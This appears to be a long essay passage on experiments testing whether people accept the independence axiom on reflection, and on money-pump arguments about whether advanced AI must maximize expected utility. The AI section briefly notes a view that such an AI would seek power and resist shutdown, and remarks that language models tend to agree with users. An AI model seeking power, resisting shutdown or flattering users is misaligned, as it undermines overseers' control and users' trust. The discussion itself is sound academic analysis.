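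Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered their subjects the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence requires someone who prefers p to q to choose the mixture containing q over the otherwise identical mixture containing p. Only 14% adopted this rule, so the subjects weren't just accepting every rule they were offered.

If people change their choices to fit independence because they see a mistake, they should be less willing to change them to fit the opposite rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 500 people online. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit the opposite rule in 31% too.

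Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each axiom separately, using tests that allow for one person contributing several observations. They found that when people revised their choices, they favoured the real rule over its opposite for only two of the six axioms. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. Despite its name, this is a different axiom from independence. In a new experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the second result. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

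Bayle and colleagues say the lack of a difference for independence suggests that people reject the axiom as a norm. They also say that people may not recognize a violation because mixtures are too complicated. The first explanation assumes that people understood the axiom, and the second that they did not.

The online results fit the second better. A person who rewrites their choices to satisfy the opposite of independence has probably not understood either rule. This removes much of the support that Nielsen and Rehbeck's revisions seemed to give Savage, but it doesn't support Allais by showing that people reject independence after careful thought.

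### Does better understanding lead to acceptance?

The understanding/acceptance principle holds that the better people understand a principle, the more readily they accept it. If so, people who score higher on reasoning tests should tend to side with the correct principle. Stanovich and West used individual differences across many reasoning tasks to narrow down the explanations for why people depart from norms. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, replied that there was little evidence that the principle could help choose between rival norms. The Allais problem requires such a choice, because both sides offer a norm.

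Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment gives more direct evidence on this. It included ten questions on cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to check a tempting answer before giving it. Among people with below-average scores who had adopted the independence axiom but made choices that broke it, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. So the more reflective people were no more likely to side with Savage, and if anything less likely. People also took longer to start dropping the axiom (41 seconds) than to start changing their choices to fit it (28 seconds).

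But people who did better on questions about how the experiment worked were more likely to adopt independence. Once Nielsen and Rehbeck allowed for this, the reflection score no longer predicted who adopted it. Understanding the task seems to make independence more attractive in the abstract, while reflection doesn't make people defer to it when it conflicts with their choices. That last result comes only from people who adopted independence and then broke it, so it doesn't show how reflective people in general regard it.

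### Repeating choices without an argument

Some inconsistencies may disappear when people choose again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 decision problems five times. They provided no feedback and mentioned no axioms, and subjects could put off a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, 40% of subjects behaved as expected utility maximizers with strict preferences, nearly twice as many as in the first. The number who violated independence fell over the rounds.

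Everyone in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment read an argument before choosing again. Some of the 32 people who moved into line with the sure-thing principle might have done so when choosing a second time even without reading anything. Repetition is a poor explanation for the 33 who moved away from the principle, unless their first or second choices were partly random.

Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people who learned to maximize utility had higher cognitive ability than people who did not. Their study and Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment measured different things, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment's reflection scores, though it seems to fit badly with them. People can settle into consistent choices without approving of any axiom, and can reject an axiom after thinking carefully about it.

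Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues developed a test to separate noise from preference without assuming a particular model of choice. They found systematic preferences behind both the common consequence effect seen in the Allais problem and the common ratio effect, so the Allais pattern is not just random error that practice will remove. People might still disown such preferences on reflection, as Savage disowned his, so this result does not refute the reflective defence.

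In a survey about retirement investments, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed people that they had answered differently when the same decision appeared in different forms, but did not state the axiom involved. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, participants revised their answers in the direction the independence axiom requires. The inconsistency was between choices involving simple lotteries and choices involving lotteries whose prizes were other lotteries, and no one had given participants a reason to keep it.

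### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms, so they changed it. They removed the opposite rules, which might have made the axioms look good by comparison, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also let people review all their choices related to an axiom together, even if they hadn't adopted the axiom or hadn't violated it. Many of the lotteries gave people a reason to break an axiom, which was to avoid regret. In the main part of the experiment, 237 people in Bonn saw displays that made clear which outcomes would occur together.

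Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' subjects initially adopted branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it in the end. They called it a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and did endorse it. By these definitions, 58 people violated branch independence intentionally and 6 did so by mistake. Across the four axioms they studied, about 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

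These definitions make it easier to classify a violation as intentional than as a mistake. Someone who declined the choice assistant, broke the axiom and then changed nothing counted as an intentional violator, even if they just liked making their own decisions and wanted to leave. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person went back and changed a choice. In about 71% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues called intentional, the subject had not changed their verdict on the axiom since the start.

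They also analysed only the people who had adopted each axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. This is a stricter test of intention, because these people had to withdraw their support after seeing the conflict. The intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each of the four axioms. For branch independence it fell from 91% to 63%, and 63% is not significantly different from half. Much of the disagreement between the studies is therefore about which participants to include in the analysis.

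Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they test different claims. Savage was already committed to his axiom when Allais showed that his choices violated it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck study people in much the same position. The reflective defence is broader, because it applies to anyone who comes to understand the principle. Leaving out people who never wanted the rule removes those most likely to disagree with it, although some of them may not have understood it.

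People can also approve of an abstract rule before they see what it could require them to give up. A picture of coloured circles does not show that following independence might mean giving up a guaranteed prize. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects saw both lotteries and an argument about them, which made the axiom's implications easier to see but also put an outside authority on one side. Subjects who are shown a conflict with a rule they chose themselves face less of that pressure, though they may still want to look consistent.

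The best-supported pattern across these experiments seems to be that people give up violations more readily when they have no reason for them. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, Savage's argument led at most 48% of people with the Allais pattern to conform to his axiom, but at least 59% of those with the reverse pattern. Herweg and colleagues' results for first-order stochastic dominance also support this. This axiom says that a person should not choose a lottery if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some. Among people who had adopted it, only 13% of classifiable violations were intentional.

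Here is one of their dominance problems.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the axiom's standard. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. But someone who imagines the last column coming up might choose the second lottery to avoid missing out on €30. With displays that made such comparisons possible, 52% of people violated dominance at least once. None of another 112 people did so when they saw only a list of prizes and probabilities for each lottery.

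The results were different for branch independence, which many people still violated when the display made the shared outcome clearer. With the plain lists, 47% of people violated it at least once, compared with 40% with the displays that linked the outcomes. In both cases, most of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were intentional.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time while using the same lotteries and the same kind of subjects. Such an experiment would also need to test whether each person understood the axiom, and to include a group that chose again without reading any argument. Humphrey and Kruse call for more work on how the way an axiom is explained affects whether people accept it, as do Nielsen and Rehbeck.

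## What the result means for the claim that advanced AI must maximize expected utility

Some researchers have used independence, the lottery counterpart of Savage's axiom, to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to their coherence argument, an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility theory will sometimes throw away things it wants, and a sufficiently capable AI won't do that. They conclude that such an AI will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.

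The philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The argument matters for safety because, as Thornley writes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), people who accept it often go on to suggest that such an AI will seek power and resist attempts to shut it down.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, introduces the idea with an example from Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. This is a simple money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

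Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He concludes only that if humans can't see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes, the AI will look to them as if it had consistent preferences. He describes his examples as intuitive reasons to expect a theorem, not as proofs.

### Theorems, reflection and exploitation

People who think a capable AI would satisfy independence could appeal to a representation theorem, to what the AI would conclude on reflection, or to the threat of exploitation. Human experiments are directly relevant only to the appeal to reflection.

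In the standard representation theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness (the agent can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them), transitivity, continuity and independence. Since independence is one of the theorem's conditions, the theorem gives someone with the Allais pattern no reason to accept that axiom.

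The appeal to reflection extends Savage's defence to machines by holding that a capable agent would recognize its violations as errors and remove them. Yudkowsky reasons much as Savage did. He compares $1 million for certain with a 90% chance of $5 million, and advises the reader to imagine how much the first million would improve their life and how much another four would add. The gamble is worth taking if the extra improvement is at least one-ninth of the first. This test gives the same answer when both chances of winning are halved, so anyone who relies on it will be consistent. Yudkowsky answers the objection that certainty feels good by saying that a minute of that feeling is a poor reason to give up millions. But many experimental subjects who read Savage's similar argument kept the Allais pattern.

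Whether an agent can be exploited does not depend on what it thinks of its own choices. A person could endorse the Allais pattern after careful thought and still lose money because of it, so these experiments can't refute the part of the coherence argument about exploitation.

### Paying twice to move a switch

Yudkowsky's money pump uses a switch with two settings, A and B. A coin will be tossed in one minute. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch is set to.

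| | Switch at A | Switch at B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |
| After tails | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |

The switch starts at A. Many people prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so suppose the agent does too and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people prefer the certain million, so suppose the agent pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has now spent two cents to end up where it began. If the coin lands heads instead, the agent loses only the first penny, but in both cases it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

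This is the common ratio form of the Allais problem, with both chances of winning halved. A similar scheme works for Savage's gambles if a trader reveals whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11 before offering a final swap. If it is, the remaining choice is between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Someone who would take the $500,000 at that point will pay to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4 before the reveal, then pay to swap back after it. Someone who would take the ten chances in eleven will likewise pay to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, then pay to swap back. Only a person who is indifferent at that point avoids both schemes.

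### Foresight and a better money pump

Someone making the offers can profit from the agent's switch only if the agent fails to foresee the second offer and ignores its earlier plan once the coin has landed.

An agent that knows it will move the switch back after tails can avoid losing the two cents by declining to pay the first penny, which would gain it nothing. But it then keeps a 50% chance of $1 million, although it would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, because it can't trust itself to leave the switch at B.

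The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that a money pump proves little if the agent doesn't know which trades it will be offered, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he therefore gives one that works on an agent with foresight. The version below uses Savage's gambles and invented fees. The agent holds a ticket that gives it Gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace Gamble 3 with Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 with Gamble 1, for $2. An agent with the Allais pattern will accept either offer if its preferences are strong enough to justify the fee.

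Before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of $2,500,000, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. It can work this out, and it knows it will accept the later offer anyway. So when the trader offers to go away for $1 before the toss, the agent pays, though it could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing every offer.

This argument is much stronger than the switch, because the agent's own foresight leads it to pay. It still requires a trader, or circumstances that present the same options. It also requires what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the agent, not on what might have happened earlier.

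### Keeping to a plan

Some theorists reject separability. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends agents who choose a plan for the whole sequence of decisions and then carry it out. With Yudkowsky's switch, such an agent pays one penny for setting B and refuses the second trade. It loses a penny if the coin lands heads, but in exchange it got the 45% chance it wanted.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, reaches a similar result by letting an agent's later preferences depend on the risks it has already borne. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. When one child wins the toss, the other argues that she should toss again, since she prefers a toss. She refuses because the losing child has already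 had a fair chance. Her preference after the toss takes into account that the other child could have won, so nobody can use it to make her toss forever.

Neither defence explains why an agent should want the Allais pattern. The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a reason. She argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, as well as in their utilities and beliefs. Her theory calculates the value of a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

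Suppose instead that r(p) = p², and that $500,000 has utility 0.5 on a scale where winning nothing has utility 0 and winning $2,500,000 has utility 1. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.5, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.495, so the agent prefers Gamble 1. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10², or 0.01, so the agent prefers Gamble 4. These preferences fit the Allais pattern, even though the agent follows a definite rule and isn't confused about the probabilities.

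Such a rule may make less difference over a lifetime. If an agent faces many separate gambles whose results add up, and applies the rule to the total, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the agent will choose much as an expected utility maximizer would. This doesn't hold when one loss can ruin the agent or when gains and losses compound.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and its choices at each point depend only on what is still possible. McClennen and Machina can accept this result because they reject the second condition. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a related objection to theories that drop independence but keep a complete ranking of options. An agent that follows such a theory may be indifferent between two options at a later choice, yet change an earlier decision when one replaces the other.

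Gustafsson argues that plan-keeping loses its appeal once someone spells out how it works. If the agent keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it, it acts against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it admits that the original preferences were a problem. If adopting a plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an option that the original problem didn't include. And if it cares about having made the plan, or about avoiding exploitation for its own sake, it is giving weight to something in the past.

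These replies have some force against the claim that a person with the Allais pattern is rational, but they give less support to a prediction about AI. An engineer could build a system that selects a complete plan and carries it out, and a trader would make no money from it, whether or not philosophers considered it rational. The reply about changed preferences supports the prediction even less. A system that adjusts its preferences whenever it makes a plan could keep violating independence in how it selects plans without ever losing money to a trader.

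### Thornley's objection

Thornley mainly objects that the theorems people cite don't support the coherence argument. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage have nothing to do with losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Yudkowsky says he really has in mind Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies (those that another available strategy beats). But Thornley points out that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

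Completeness is the axiom Thornley thinks an advanced AI might violate. Imagine someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. The dollar may well not change anything, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone with a gap could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar, but their preferences never force them to do this. They can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences. It can therefore avoid money pumps for completeness without maximizing expected utility.

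Defenders have replied that this criticism defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. In Yudkowsky's looser sense, a coherence theorem links the absence of a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour to a particular kind of consistency, and such theorems exist. That is a fair point about the term, but it doesn't show that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences, and without that step the conclusion about expected utility doesn't follow.

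Thornley's objection is less helpful to an agent with the Allais pattern. He notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. This is true of the argument for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, but Gustafsson's argument against the Allais pattern itself doesn't use completeness. It relies on the agent's strict preferences, which push it towards paying at every step. So an AI with incomplete preferences might avoid exploitation, as Thornley says, but if it also had the Allais pattern, it would still lose money unless it kept to plans or took account of past risks.

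### Would immunity be worth the cost?

Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, questions this argument. Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, so not every axiom has a money pump to support it. Bales also doubts that advanced AI will be immune to exploitation. And even if it did behave as an expected utility maximizer, knowing this might not help us predict what it would do.

Bales observes that an AI gains nothing from immunity to trades that nobody will offer. A would-be exploiter has to know the AI's preferences and have the goods to trade. The exploiter could also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and perfect consistency protects against none of these. The computation needed for immunity can be intractable, and working to remove inconsistencies leaves less effort for other things, such as learning about finance.

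Company boards are evidence that successful decision-makers can remain exploitable in principle. Boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's own preferences are consistent. With three directors, a majority might prefer X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). Strong competitive pressure on companies hasn't eliminated majority voting. The analogy is loose, because a board isn't a single mind and rarely meets a trader who offers it every trade in the cycle.

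On prediction, Bales argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may just want different things at different times. Katja Grace discusses the same difficulty in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A traveller who flies abroad and then home has paid to end up where they started, but would not worry that the airline had pumped them for money.

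The Allais pattern can be consistent with maximizing expected utility if winning nothing after refusing a sure fortune counts as a different outcome from winning nothing when no sure fortune was on offer. A useful prediction about AI therefore needs some restriction on what the AI cares about, and the axioms don't provide one.

Grace nevertheless argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Bales also accepts a weaker version of the argument, that the threat of exploitation pushes AI closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems much easier to defend than the claim that every capable agent must maximize expected utility, but it leaves open how strong the push is and how close it brings AI to doing so.

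### From people to machines

The human experiments aren't direct evidence of what a highly capable AI would conclude about independence. Their subjects were students, executives and members of the public who spent minutes, or at most a few hours, on the problem, and some probably misunderstood the axiom. A defender of the coherence argument can argue that a better reasoner would understand the axiom and accept it.

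A more intelligent agent may be more likely to accept independence, but the experiments give this idea little support. Subjects who scored higher on a test of reflection were no more likely to side with independence when their choices conflicted with it. Allais understood the axiom well and still rejected it. If the disagreement is about whether certainty has value, more intelligence may not settle it, because neither side is making an arithmetic error.

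Greater sophistication might even make consistency harder, because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to reconcile. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. That evidence is only suggestive, since the animals and the humans faced very different kinds of choice.

Training might also lead an AI to satisfy independence without any reflection. In reinforcement learning, developers usually train a system to earn the highest average reward over many attempts. A system that takes a certain reward of 1 over a 90% chance of 5 will average 1 instead of 4.5, so training will tend to remove that habit, whatever reasons the system might give for it. The system would then maximize expected reward in situations like those it trained on, but it might behave differently elsewhere. Developers who worried about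 disasters could instead score the system on its worst results, which can favour choices that violate independence.

Competition between systems could have a similar effect if violations put a system at a large enough disadvantage. The human experiments are no evidence against either route, because neither requires an agent to recognize an error.

### Tests of language models

Researchers have also looked at the choices that existing AI systems make. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a scale of utilities to the answers. They then compared the value a model seemed to place on a lottery with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the possible outcomes. The two were closer in larger models.

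We would expect this trend from the coherence argument, and it appeared in systems that nobody had explicitly trained to satisfy independence. But a system can fit expected utility well on average and still show the Allais pattern. Suppose $500,000 has utility 0.9. An expected utility maximizer then values Gamble 1 at 0.9 and Gamble 2 at 0.901, and values Gamble 3 at 0.099 and Gamble 4 at 0.1, so it prefers Gambles 2 and 4. A bonus of 0.002 for certainty would make it choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, which produces the Allais pattern. An error that small would barely show in an average over many lotteries.

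Mazeika and colleagues also measured first choices. The models had no chance to reconsider after reading Savage's argument or Allais's, so the results can't show whether a model would regard a violation as a mistake.

The problems with the human experiments would be worse in a reflective test on a language model. Models are trained on many discussions of the Allais problem, so a model may repeat the textbook answer if the problem is presented in a familiar form. Models also tend to agree with users, which makes compliance an even more likely explanation for a changed answer than it is with human subjects. An experimenter could reduce both problems by disguising the gambles, arguing against both kinds of choice equally often, and then testing the model on new gambles.
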